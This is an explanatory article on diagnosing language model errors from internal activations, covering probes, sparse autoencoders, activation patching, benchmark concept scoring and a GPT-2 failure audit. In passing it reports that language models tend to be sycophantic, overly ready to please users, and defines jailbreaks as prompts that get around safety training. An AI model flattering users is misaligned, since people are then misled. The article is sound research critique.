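# Diagnosing Language Model Failures from Internal Concept Representations

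## Concepts inside a language model and how they can fail

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one piece at a time. As it produces an answer, it computes many numbers, which anyone who can run the model can record. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, have learned to identify patterns in these numbers that represent concepts a person can name, such as a country or an intermediate sum. When the model gets a task wrong, they can investigate whether, for example, a concept the task needed never formed or was replaced by another.

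### One wrong answer

When asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger, language models have often answered 9.11. Several explanations fit this error, and the output alone doesn't show which is right. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, attributes the error to how models split text into pieces. 9.11 often becomes 9, a point and 11, while 9.8 becomes 9, a point and 8, so comparing the last pieces makes 9.11 seem bigger.

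*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) reports behavior that this account does not predict. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta released in 2024, always got 9.8 versus 9.11 wrong when the prompt used a "Q: ... A:" layout but always got it right when the prompt ended in "Answer:". In the failing layout it still got 3.4 versus 3.25 right, although 25 exceeds 4 just as 11 exceeds 8. *Scalably Understanding AI with AI* (Steinhardt) describes how his group investigated the same mistake with Monitor, an interface that attaches plain-language descriptions to a model's neurons.

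The explanations call for different remedies. If the problem is how numbers are split, the remedy is to split them differently, but rewording the prompt might be enough if the problem is the layout. An internal diagnosis is worth doing when it can distinguish such cases.

### Tokens, layers and directions

The pieces of text are tokens: words, word fragments and special characters. A model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, 32 of them in the Llama model above. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe the two parts of a layer. Attention moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes information within each position. Neither part overwrites the list it receives. Each adds its result to it, so that at any one position

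$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}$$

where $h^{(l)}$ is the list after layer $l$, and $a^{(l)}$ and $m^{(l)}$ are the contributions of attention and the MLP. This running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the sum at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. The list of numbers at one layer for one token is an activation. In GPT-2 small, an old model that researchers still use because it is easy to study, an activation in the residual stream has 768 numbers.

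A single one of those numbers rarely stands for anything nameable. The usual assumption is that a concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across the whole list. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write this linear representation hypothesis as

$$h(x) \approx \sum_j \rho_j(x)\, w_j$$

Here $x$ is the input, $\rho_j(x)$ is how strongly property $j$ (such as "mentions a dog") applies to it, and $w_j$ is the direction for that property. The more a text has to do with dogs, the further its activation lies along the dog direction, and a pattern like this is called a concept representation.

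The hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions holds for some concepts but probably not for all. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) cites work showing that the strong version, in which every concept is a direction, is false for some models. Also, a list of 768 numbers allows only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, so a model that represents more concepts than that must let some directions overlap. This overlap, called superposition, means that a reading of one concept can pick up traces of others.

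### Reading a concept and changing it

A probe is a small classifier that reads one chosen concept from activations. A researcher collects texts, labels each one for whether the concept is present, runs them through the model and fits a direction $w$ and an offset $b$ so that

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

comes out near 1 when the concept is present and near 0 when it is not. Suppose that a model's activations had only three numbers, and that on the token "11" in "9.11" the activation was $h = (2,\ 0.1,\ -1)$. A probe for "calendar date" with $w = (0, 0, -2)$ and $b = -1$ would compute $2 - 1 = 1$, and $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. The probe would put the chance that the activation carries the idea of a date at 73%.

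Probes find only what somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, give the two steps, encoding and reconstruction, as

$$z = f(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = g(W_d z + b_d)$$

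The activation $h$ has $D$ numbers and the code $z$ has $K$, with $K$ much larger than $D$. Each dictionary entry is a feature, whose direction is a column of $W_d$ and whose strength on a given token (also called its activation) is the matching number in $z$. Training makes $\hat{h}$ resemble $h$ while keeping most entries of $z$ at zero. The dictionary that Sandoval used for the Llama model has 32,768 features and lets 50 of them be active on any one token.

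The invented activation $h = (2,\ 0.1,\ -1)$ can serve again, with a dictionary of four features:

| Feature | Direction | $W_e h + b_e$ | Strength $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| decimal number | (1, 0, 0) | 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 | 1.8 |
| question | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 | 0 |
| price | (0, 0, 1) | −1 − 0.2 = −1.2 | 0 |
| calendar date | (0, 0, −1) | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 0.8 |

The encoder uses the same directions as the decoder and subtracts 0.2 from each result, and $f$ sets negative numbers to zero. With $b_d$ at zero and $g$ leaving its input unchanged, the reconstruction is 1.8 times the first direction plus 0.8 times the last, or $\hat{h} = (1.8,\ 0,\ -0.8)$. This is close to $h$ and can be described in words as mostly a decimal number and somewhat a date. "Price" and "calendar date" share an axis, which is a small case of superposition. The code omits the small "question" component that was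 present in the activation.

A feature label is a short description, usually written by another language model, of the texts that activate a feature most strongly. Marcílio-Jr and Eler gave GPT5-mini the top 16 contexts for each of 36,864 features from the small model SmolLM2 and asked for a concise description. Some labels were clear, such as the one for keyboard keys and shortcuts, but another combined file extensions, abbreviations and the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal".

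Even a clear label for a feature can be misleading. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined features that seemed to represent reasoning because they responded more to reasoning text than to other text. Across 22 configurations of models, layers and datasets, between 45% and 90% of these candidates also responded when the researchers inserted a few associated tokens into text without reasoning. Many of these features may therefore track words that tend to accompany reasoning.

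Other operations change a concept rather than read it:

- Ablation removes a feature or direction during a run, to see what changes in the output.
- Steering adds or strengthens a direction during a run, to push the output a certain way.
- Activation patching copies an activation from one run, layer or position into another. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, a researcher copies activations from a run on "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is" and watches whether the output moves from Paris to Rome.

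### What can go wrong with a concept

The simplest diagnosis is that the concept is absent. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from October 2024, the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", and it continued with "pickleball". The model had no information about an athlete by that name, so it guessed a plausible sport. Steering cannot bring out a fact that the model never learned, but developers can supply the information or train the model to decline. Absence is also the hardest diagnosis to establish, because a search can miss a concept that is present. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the researcher may have picked the wrong layer or too small a dictionary.

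A concept can also activate when it should not, or stand in for another. When a user asked the same Claude model for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper on image recognition that other people wrote. Lindsey and colleagues traced the error with an attribution graph, which maps which tokens and features influenced which others. They built the graph from a transcoder, a sparse replacement for some of the model's own layers. By default, features for "can't answer" push the model toward an apology, and features for "known answer" suppress them. Karpathy's name was familiar enough to activate some of the "known answer" features, even though the model did not know a paper he had written. When the researchers inhibited those features strongly enough, the model refused to answer.

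Timing matters because a token passes through the layers only once, from bottom to top. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) includes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" is not in the prompt, but a pattern for it forms partway through the layers, and the model then outputs 8. If "spider" formed only near the top, the layers that retrieve leg counts would already have run. A researcher looking at the last layers would then find the right intermediate concept but a wrong answer. The range of layers where a correction works can be narrow. In Sandoval's experiments on the Llama model, copying the attention output of layer 10 from a correct run into a failing one corrected the answer, but doing the same at any layer from 11 to 28 did not.

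A concept may form early enough to be used and still have no effect on the task. Anthropic showed Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the model's internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked what language the passage was in, Claude answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, however, it still wrote fluent Spanish. This was not a failure, but it shows that a pattern that one task depends on can have no effect on another. When the unused pattern is the one that would have produced the right answer, the model fails despite having the necessary information. Researchers use the term "knowledge-action gap" for the difference between what they can decode from the activations and what the output shows.

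The remaining possibility is that an irrelevant concept drives the answer. Sandoval explains the 9.11 error this way. In the failing layout, one feature for the question-and-answer format responded 1.53 times as strongly as in the working layout, and another, for question prefixes, responded 1.64 times as strongly. On his account, these features override others that handle the size of numbers. If he is right, the model had the features it needed to compare the numbers, but the question's layout, which has no bearing on which number is larger, led it to the wrong answer.

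These diagnoses can be hard to tell apart. For example, a probe at the last layer can't distinguish a concept that forms too late from one that forms in time but isn't used.

### How much evidence a diagnosis has

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims about model internals using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. From bottom to top, its levels are association, intervention and the counterfactual, which concerns what would have happened in a particular case if one thing had been different. In their example, if activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, refusal can be decoded from that layer. This does not show that the layer computes refusal, since an earlier layer may encode something else that affects both the activations and the refusal. If replacing the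 activation changes how often the model refuses, the activation affects refusal under the tested conditions, but this does not show that it will do so for novel jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training).

"The model failed because this concept was missing" is a counterfactual claim that the model would have answered this input correctly if the concept had been present. Researchers can test this claim by making one edit and rerunning the prompt, which a physician cannot do with a patient. The result applies only to that edit on that prompt. Joshi and colleagues argue that generalizing it to other inputs requires a model of the causal structure, which a single rerun cannot provide.

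Shi and colleagues have a finer scale of six levels. At the lowest, the activation carries some statistical information about a feature; at the highest, an account in terms of features predicts what would happen, inside the model and in its behavior, under changes that the account was not fitted to. Neither scale asks whether anything got fixed, and for a failure that is the obvious thing to ask. A ladder for diagnoses therefore needs rungs for repair:

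1. The concept differs between failed and successful runs. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) compares such runs for GPT-2 small on a fill-in-the-blank task that the model gets right about 80% of the time. A classifier using the 100 most telling SAE features reached an AUROC of 0.927. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case, here a failed run, above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The raw activations did as well, at 0.929, so the dictionary contributed names rather than predictive power. A difference can also be a mere symptom. In Sandoval's failing runs, formatting tokens took up 75.6% of layer 10's attention output, against 59.4% in the working ones, but when he varied that share directly, between 40% and 60%, the error did not budge.

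2. A probe can decode the concept. This is more specific than a difference, because the researcher named the concept beforehand and can test the probe on fresh texts. It is still association. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a probe can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output, and they would use probes only to generate hypotheses.

3. Changing the concept changes the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed its "Texas" features and activated "California" features instead, it answered Sacramento. Anthropic's swap of "spider" for "ant" turned 8 legs into 6. Both experiments show that the model uses the concept, but both turned a right answer into a wrong one, which is a good deal easier than the reverse.

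4. Changing the concept repairs the failure without breaking other cases. Sandoval's transplant of layer 10 attention corrected 9.8 versus 9.11 in 1,000 trials out of 1,000, and the reverse transplant produced the error in a prompt that had worked. The thousand trials are weaker than they sound. He ran the model at temperature 0, where it always picks its most probable token, so repeating one prompt adds almost nothing. Of the five number pairs he tried, two showed the error and the transplant fixed one. He lists no result for the three pairs that the model already had right, which leaves open whether the transplant would have spoiled them. It also replaced attention output wholesale, so the success does not single out the format features as the culprit; the evidence against those is still a difference between runs.

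5. A lasting repair based on the diagnosis works on new cases. Every intervention described so far ends with the run, and on the next prompt the model is as it was. A lasting repair changes the model's weights, its training data or the instructions that accompany every request. The test is then on questions that played no part in the diagnosis. The pair that Sandoval's transplant failed to fix, 10.9 versus 10.11, is the kind of case that such a test exists to catch.

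## Scoring a model concept by concept across benchmarks

Sandoval started from one known error, but a developer more often starts from a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers, and wants to know what the wrong answers have in common. The overall score is little help. In one analysis of MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, a model scored 54% overall but between 27% and 74% on individual topics. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) cites that spread as a reason for its method, Competency Gaps, which breaks scores down by SAE feature rather than by topic.

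### From item scores to concept scores

The method needs a model, an SAE with labeled features, and benchmarks whose items (the individual questions) each have a score between 0 and 1. The researchers run the text of item $i$ through the model, record how strongly feature $c$ responds to each token, and average over the item's tokens:

$$\tilde{s}_{c,i} = \frac{1}{|x_i|}\sum_j \mathrm{SAE}(x_{i,j},\, c)$$

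Here $x_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th token and $|x_i|$ is the number of tokens. Averaging keeps long questions from counting for more than short ones. The concept's score on benchmark $b$ is the average item score $m_b(i)$, with each item weighted by how active the concept was in it:

$$\chi^{(b,c)} = \frac{\sum_i m_b(i)\,\tilde{s}_{c,i}}{\sum_i \tilde{s}_{c,i}}$$

Suppose a benchmark has four items, and the model gets two right:

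| Item | Score | Concept activation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Sum | 2 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The concept scores 0.1 / 1.0 = 0.1, against an accuracy of 0.5. Some algebra shows where the difference comes from:

$$\chi^{(b,c)} = \bar{m} + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(m, \tilde{s})}{\bar{s}}$$

where $\bar{m}$ is the accuracy, $\bar{s}$ is the concept's average activation, and the covariance measures whether the two rise and fall together across items. In the example it is −0.1, so the formula gives 0.5 − 0.1/0.25 = 0.1. A concept that is equally active in every item scores exactly the accuracy. It scores lower only if it tends to be more active where the model fails. So the concept score is a correlation in other units, and it belongs on the lowest rung of the ladder for diagnoses, where a concept merely differs between failed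 and successful runs.

To combine benchmarks, the researchers take a plain average over $\mathcal{B}_c$, the benchmarks in which the concept is active at all:

$$X^{(c)} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}_c|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{B}_c} \chi^{(b,c)}$$

A small benchmark therefore counts as much as a large one. The formula also doesn't correct for how hard a benchmark is. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in the study, got 42.7% on MATH, so a concept that was equally active in every MATH problem and in no other benchmark would score 0.427, regardless of how well the model handled that concept.

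A concept is a "model gap" if $X^{(c)}$ falls below a threshold that Bohacek and colleagues set at $e^{-5}$, or about 0.007. The model must therefore fail nearly every item in which the concept is noticeably active. But when a feature responds to only one item, a single wrong answer gives it a score of exactly 0 and makes it a gap. On Gemma 2 2B, more than 10,000 of about 16,400 concepts count as gaps, which is hard to explain with such a low threshold unless many of those concepts appear in very few items.

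The same activations also measure how well a benchmark covers a concept. The researchers add up the concept's activation over all the benchmark's items and divide by the total for an average concept. They then average this ratio over the benchmarks in the suite and call the concept missing if the result is below the same threshold.

### Weak concepts and missing ones

Bohacek and colleagues applied the method to five open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, all small by current standards. The main suite had ten benchmarks: two on factual accuracy, two on mathematics, four on reasoning and two on social bias. They report the most detailed results for Llama 3.1 8B, using a 65,536-feature SAE that the company Goodfire had trained on layer 19.

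The lowest-scoring concepts included "The assistant needs to politely reject or redirect inappropriate requests" and another about keeping professional boundaries. Others concerned historical dates, cooking times, palindrome-checking algorithms and the addition operator. The highest-scoring concepts included iterating through sequences in a program and "Assistant expressing commitment to help or do its best". Bohacek and colleagues interpret these results as showing that the model does well on agreeable behavior and badly on its opposite, which fits earlier findings that language models are sycophantic, or too ready to please the user.

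The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because the item scores don't measure the behavior in the label. A high score for "iteration in programming" means that the model did well on items whose text activated that feature, not that it programs well, since none of the ten benchmarks sets programming tasks. Similarly, a low score for polite refusal doesn't show that the model refuses badly. On these benchmarks the researchers read the features from the question, before the model has answered, and score whether the answer is right. The model may therefore fail an item containing something that resembles an inappropriate request for reasons unrelated to refusing. Concepts about boundaries in roleplay are also among the least covered in the suite, so some of the low scores in this family may be based on few items.

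Concept labels can also be hard to interpret. One of Llama 3.1 8B's weak concepts was labeled "Image contrast adjustments in photo editing and computer vision", although the model handles only text. The researchers found that image metadata, Photoshop scripts and tutorials had activated it. Checking what activates a concept seems necessary before acting on its label, and the researchers built a web application for doing this.

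The other models' results partly agree with Llama's. Time-related words were also among the worst concepts for Qwen3-4B, but "Months of the year" was among the best for Mistral 7B. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the outputs of a reasoning model, scored well on mentions of variables and on LaTeX code, but poorly on multi-digit numbers and boxed numerical answers. Bohacek and colleagues interpreted this as skill with the form of mathematics but not its substance. For these three models, they listed only concepts active in at least five benchmarks and at least 50 items, which excludes scores based on one or two questions.

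The coverage results are easier to check, since anyone can read a benchmark. For Llama, 314 concepts, under 1% of the dictionary, were missing from the entire suite, including "The assistant explaining why it needs more information" and one about regulatory compliance. Discussions of English Premier League football were among the best-covered concepts. In a separate analysis with Qwen3-4B, the researchers looked for pairs of concepts that rarely occurred together in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The pairs suggested that MMLU had no questions about the Arab Spring or the Cuban Missile Crisis, and a keyword search and manual review confirmed this. They also found that "compilation" and "computer security" were among the least covered concepts in SWE-Bench, a test of software repair. None of the benchmark's twelve code repositories is a compiler or a security project.

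### What the robustness checks can show

Other researchers have found that SAEs trained on the same data can learn different features, so it matters whether the scores are stable. Bohacek and colleagues repeated the Llama analysis 100 times, each time dropping a random 20% of the items in every benchmark. The concept scores had a small standard deviation of 0.014. Some of that stability arises because any two runs share most of their items. For a simple average, dropping a random fifth of the items produces only half the spread that drawing a new sample of the original size would. More importantly, random removal cannot reveal a bias in the scores. If a concept scores low because it appears mainly in hard questions, it will still score low after a random fifth of the questions are removed.

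The researchers also deleted the 100 items in which the 100 best-scoring concepts were most prominent, and the median concept score fell by 0.6%. Doing the same for the 100 worst-scoring concepts raised it by 1.3%. These results follow almost by construction, although the researchers conclude from them that the method finds meaningful information about concepts. A concept scores low because the items in which it is active have low scores, and deleting low-scoring items raises an average. In the four-item example, deleting item 3 raises the accuracy from 0.5 to 0.67 and the concept's own score from 0.1 to 0.2, and it would do so even if the activations were random numbers. A more informative comparison would delete equally low-scoring items chosen without regard to the concept.

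The check with another model's SAE is the most informative, though perhaps not in the way Bohacek and colleagues intended. They kept Llama's item scores but replaced its activations and features with those of Gemma 2 2B, and found similar themes. One weakness was labeled "Explaining time requirements and duration" with Llama's features and "Dates and numeric sequences" with Gemma's. Legal reasoning and code were strengths in both analyses. The researchers stress that only the themes match, not the individual concepts, and take this to mean that the method works even for a model that has no SAE of its own.

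But Gemma's activations contain nothing about what happened inside Llama. If they lead to the same weaknesses, then the weaknesses can be found from the text of the items and a list of which ones Llama got wrong. This undercuts Bohacek and colleagues' main reason for using an SAE instead of ordinary text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text), which is that embeddings would separate the analysis from the model under test. However, two models trained on similar text may have learned similar concepts, in which case Gemma's features are a fair substitute for Llama's. The experiment can't show which explanation is right. Running the same formula with text embeddings in place of features would help, because if the same themes appeared, there would be little reason to think they depended on anything internal.

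### The hard-question confound

Bohacek and colleagues name two limits on diagnosis. The method cannot detect a concept that is absent from the SAE's dictionary, so it misses the simplest kind of failure, in which the model lacks the concept altogether. A concept may also score low just because it is active in the hardest items, which they call the hard-question confound. The low score for multi-digit numbers in the DeepSeek model could be an example, since problems with large numbers are probably harder for most models, not just this one. The researchers leave correcting for difficulty to future work.

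One way to correct for it is to look at how other models did on the same items. Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SkillEval*, used the answers of 3,811 language models to 9,523 questions from five benchmarks. They had GPT-4o-mini list the skills that each question requires, then merged the resulting 13,276 descriptions into 100 skills. The probability that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

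$$p_{ij} = \sigma\big(f(\alpha_j\,(\theta_i - d_j) \odot q_j)\big)$$

where $\theta_i$ lists the model's mastery of each skill and $d_j$ lists how difficult the question is on each skill. The entries of $q_j$ are 1 for the skills the question needs and 0 for the rest, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, so irrelevant skills drop out. The number $\alpha_j$ sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function $f$ is a small network whose output can never fall when mastery rises. If almost every model fails a question, the fit can put this down to a high $d_j$ instead of marking down every model's skills.

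The skill profiles were stable when Arda and colleagues retrained the system from different random starting points, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the mastery values. The system was only modestly good at telling right answers from wrong ones on questions it had not seen in training, with an AUROC of 0.72. Three annotators judged 780 pairings of a skill with a question, and a majority accepted 83.6% of them.

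These skills come from the text of the questions, but the correction would also work for SAE features. If comparable models average 0.9 on items 1 and 2 of the earlier example and 0.1 on items 3 and 4, subtracting those averages from the model's own scores leaves 0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.1. The average of these differences, weighted by the concept's activations, is −0.08. The concept had seemed to lower the model's score by 0.4, but most of that drop came from the difficulty of the questions.

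### Weaknesses found from the text alone

If much of the information is in the benchmark items, the natural competitors are methods that do not use the model's internals. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to describe the capability that each question tests, then groups similar descriptions into a tree that runs from broad to narrow capabilities. At each branch, a binomial test checks whether the model's accuracy is significantly below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 50%, 40 right answers out of 100 would be significantly below it, but 4 out of 10 would not. Competency Gaps lacks this protection against small samples in its definition of a gap, although *EvalTree* does not correct for running many tests on one tree.

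The EvalTree paper also tested whether its method could find known weaknesses. It simulated a model's results, with lower scores on questions related to ten chosen weaknesses, and measured how well each method recovered them. EvalTree did better than two other text-based methods at most lengths of the weakness list. Bohacek and colleagues have no equivalent test, though it would be easy to choose some features, lower the item scores where they are active, and see which concepts score lowest.

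A weakness found on one set of questions should also appear on new ones. In *TIDE*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) split 3,000 items from each of four benchmarks in half, looked for weaknesses in one half and checked whether their order of severity was the same in the other. In their method, a language model proposes ways to divide the questions, and the scores of the models under test determine which division to keep. TIDE's rank correlation between the halves was between 0.70 and 1.00 for all five models tested. EvalTree's ranged from −0.87 to 1.00, so the weaknesses it found often changed order. Competency Gaps has not been tested this way, and because it ranks tens of thousands of concepts, it has more opportunities for chance findings than a tree with a few dozen branches.

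Bohacek and colleagues compared their method with *AutoDetect* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which used three language-model agents to write new questions, grade the answers and direct further questions to wherever the model struggled. AutoDetect found weaknesses in 43 of its 116 categories for Llama 3.1 8B. Bohacek and colleagues had a language model match each category to SAE concepts and reported that their method recovered 42 of the 43, or 98%. However, it also flagged all 73 categories where AutoDetect had found no weakness, for a total of 115 out of 116, and on Gemma 2 2B it flagged all 116. A method that flags nearly every category will agree with almost any list of weaknesses, so the 98% is not evidence that it found the right ones.

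SAE features offer finer detail and a shared vocabulary across benchmarks. For the DeepSeek model on MATH, the weaknesses EvalTree found included the use of Vieta's formulas, which relate a polynomial's coefficients to its roots, while Competency Gaps pointed to multi-digit numbers. A teacher would recognize Vieta's formulas as a topic to revise. Trouble with multi-digit numbers would cut across topics, and a tree built from capability descriptions could easily miss it. Whether the model really has this weakness is a separate question.

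The text-based methods have gone further toward repair. Zeng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on questions generated to target the weaknesses EvalTree had found in it. Its accuracy on separate MATH questions rose 2.5 times as much as when it was trained on the same number of general mathematics questions. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 1,000 questions from AutoDetect with reference answers from GPT-4, which raised Llama 2 70B's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 51.9% to 65.0%. Some of that gain may come from imitating GPT-4. But Llama 2 7B improved more when trained on questions found by probing its own weaknesses than on questions found by probing GPT-3.5's, which suggests the targeting mattered. Both studies meet much of the standard for the top rung of the ladder, a lasting repair that works on new questions, without identifying anything inside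 the model. Bohacek and colleagues recommend retraining on the gaps their method finds, but they did not try it.

### A test with two names

Bohacek and colleagues' comparison table lists "causal validation" for their own method but not for EvalTree or AutoDetect. The evidence is an experiment in an appendix. Qwen3-4B had scored low on the concept "Foreign languages, names," so the researchers wrote a logic problem about two people and ran it ten times with the people unnamed and ten times with the names Omar and Mahmoud. The model was right 80% of the time without names and 30% with them.

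The comparison is eight correct answers against three, on one problem. If the names had no effect, a difference at least that large would still occur about 7% of the time by Fisher's exact test, a standard calculation for small counts. The researchers also didn't test a version with names such as John and Peter, so names in general, or the extra words, could have caused the errors. Even a much larger experiment of this kind would show only that a certain sort of question is harder for the model. The researchers changed the prompt but didn't directly change the activations, so feature 19086, which has that label, may have played no part in the errors. To find out, they would have to suppress the feature while the model reads the version with Omar and Mahmoud, and check whether it answers correctly more often. They report no such intervention for this concept or for any of the thousands of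 others they call gaps.

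## Comparing failed and successful runs of one task

One way to avoid the hard-question confound in Competency Gaps is to study a single task whose prompts come from a few templates and ought to be equally hard. Mahdi Naser Moghadasi and Faezeh Ghaderi did this for GPT-2 small in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*. They found a feature far stronger in failed runs than in successful ones. Its label suggested an obvious cause, but none of the three checks they then ran supported it.

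### Naming who receives an object

The task is indirect object identification. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) uses the example "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". A model can get this right by finding the names, dropping the repeated one and writing the other. Wang and colleagues traced most of this computation in GPT-2 small to 26 attention heads, the units that make up the attention layers.

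Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated 300 such prompts from four templates, 29 first names, eight places and eight objects. They let the model write its most probable continuation and counted a run as successful only if the first word was the right name. The model succeeded on 239 prompts and failed on 61.

For every prompt, they recorded the residual stream as it entered layer 8, used a public SAE to decompose it into 24,576 features, and averaged each feature's strength over the last three tokens. If a prompt ends in "gave the keys to", those tokens are "the", "keys" and "to", so the average includes the object.

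To compare the two groups of runs, they used an effect size called Cohen's *d*:

$$d = \frac{\bar{z}_{\text{fail}} - \bar{z}_{\text{success}}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{z}$ is a feature's average strength in each group, and $s$ is the standard deviation within the groups. By convention, a *d* of 0.8 is large.

With 24,576 features, a test at the usual 5% level would pass about 1,229 by chance even if none had anything to do with failure. The Holm correction keeps the chance of even one such false alarm to at most 5%. It sorts the features by p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. The smallest p-value must be below 0.05/24,576, or about 0.000002, the next below 0.05/24,575, and so on. Once a feature misses its limit, it and all the features after it fail. In the audit, 146 features passed, and 105 had an absolute *d* above 0.8.

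### The "cryptographic keys" feature

Feature 17,491 had the largest difference, with a *d* of 2.93. Its average strength was 10.28 in failed runs and 0.18 in successful ones. Its label in Neuronpedia, a public catalog of SAE features, is "references to cryptographic keys and key management concepts". It was active only in the 45 prompts whose object was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of these (93.3%) and on 19 of the other 255 (7.5%). No other object had a failure rate above 16.2%.

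Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi's first, intuitive explanation was that the word "keys" activates the concept of an encryption key, which then interferes with the computation that picks the right name. In that case, one concept would be substituting for another.

The label is doubtful, however. Neuronpedia lists the tokens that each feature makes more likely to come next, which for feature 17,491 include "stroke", "chain", "caps" and "binding". These can all follow "key", as in "keystroke", "keychain", "keycaps" and "keybinding", but Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi took them for cryptographic vocabulary. A layer 10 feature with the same Neuronpedia label promotes "stroke", "chain", "pad", "hole", "stone" and "word". Both features may represent the word "key" in general. If so, there was no mix-up with encryption.

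Feature 17,491 predicts failure about as well as a plain text search for "keys". A feature that switched on at a constant strength whenever a prompt contained the word would have a *d* of 2.91 and an AUROC of 0.838 for predicting failure, based on the published counts. Feature 17,491 had a *d* of 2.93 and an AUROC of 0.839. Its average strength was also nearly the same in the keys prompts that the model failed (14.9) as in the three that it got right (14.5). Beyond detecting the word, the feature therefore provides almost no information about whether the model will fail.

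### Three controls

As a first control, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi ablated the feature by subtracting its contribution (its strength times its direction) from the residual stream at every token. Accuracy on the keys prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three right answers to two. It should have risen if the feature had been disrupting the choice of name. Accuracy on the other 255 prompts didn't change.

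They give three possible explanations for this result and do not choose among them. The failure may already be determined by layer 8, with the feature just a by-product of having read "keys". The cause may be spread over several features, so that removing one makes no difference. Or the intervention may need to be at an earlier layer. Some evidence suggests that several features carry the same information, since the next nine on the list had a *d* between 2.66 and 2.90, close to the 2.91 of a pure detector for the word. Ablating all ten together would have been a natural next step.

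The second control asked whether the SAE was needed at all. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict failure, first from the features with the largest *d* and then from the 768 raw numbers that the SAE takes as input. The table adds the text search for comparison:

| Information given to the classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Whether the prompt contains "keys" (calculated from the counts) | 0.838 |
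| Top feature | 0.839 |
| Top 10 features | 0.837 |
| Top 20 features | 0.872 |
| Top 50 features | 0.920 |
| Top 100 features | 0.927 |
| All 24,576 features | 0.933 |
| Raw activations | 0.929 |

The top ten features together predict failure no better than the first one alone, as we would expect if all ten respond to the same word. Even the raw activations, which do as well as the top 100 features, may mostly encode the text itself. The other seven objects had failure rates between 0% and 16.2%, so a classifier given only the object in the sentence would also do better than 0.838. The audit doesn't include this baseline, so we don't know how much better.

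For the third control, they generated four new sets of 300 prompts, each with a different random seed, and left the model and the SAE unchanged. The model failed on between 75.0% and 93.3% of the keys prompts in every set, so the effect of the word is real. But feature 17,491 ranked first only in the original set. Feature 7,536 ranked first in two of the new sets, and features 19,149 and 10,960 in one each. All three were among the original top five, with a *d* of at least 2.78, so a slightly different sample was enough to reorder them. The original set was also the most extreme of the five, with the highest failure rate on keys prompts and the lowest overall accuracy.

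Most of the 146 significant features also depended on this one word. When Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi repeated the analysis without the keys prompts, only five features passed the Holm correction, and the largest *d* was about 1.40. Part of the drop is due to the smaller sample, since only 19 failures remained. The two researchers found no clear explanation for those 19.

### What the model wrote instead

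*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* counts any first word other than the right name as a failure and does not report what the model wrote instead. The encryption explanation assumes that the model wrote the wrong name, but other work on the task makes this doubtful. Wang and colleagues compared only the two names and found that GPT-2 small gave the right one the higher probability in 99.3% of 100,000 prompts. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), using the same model and scoring, found that it did so in 100% of a smaller sample.

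However, the right name had an average probability of only 49% in Wang and colleagues' prompts, so about half went to other words. In an example from the documentation of TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability research, John gives a bottle of milk to someone, and GPT-2 small assigns "Mary" a probability of 70%, "the" 4.7%, "John" 4.5%, "them" 4.1% and "his" 2.7%. Most of the probability on these alternatives to "Mary" goes to words that aren't names.

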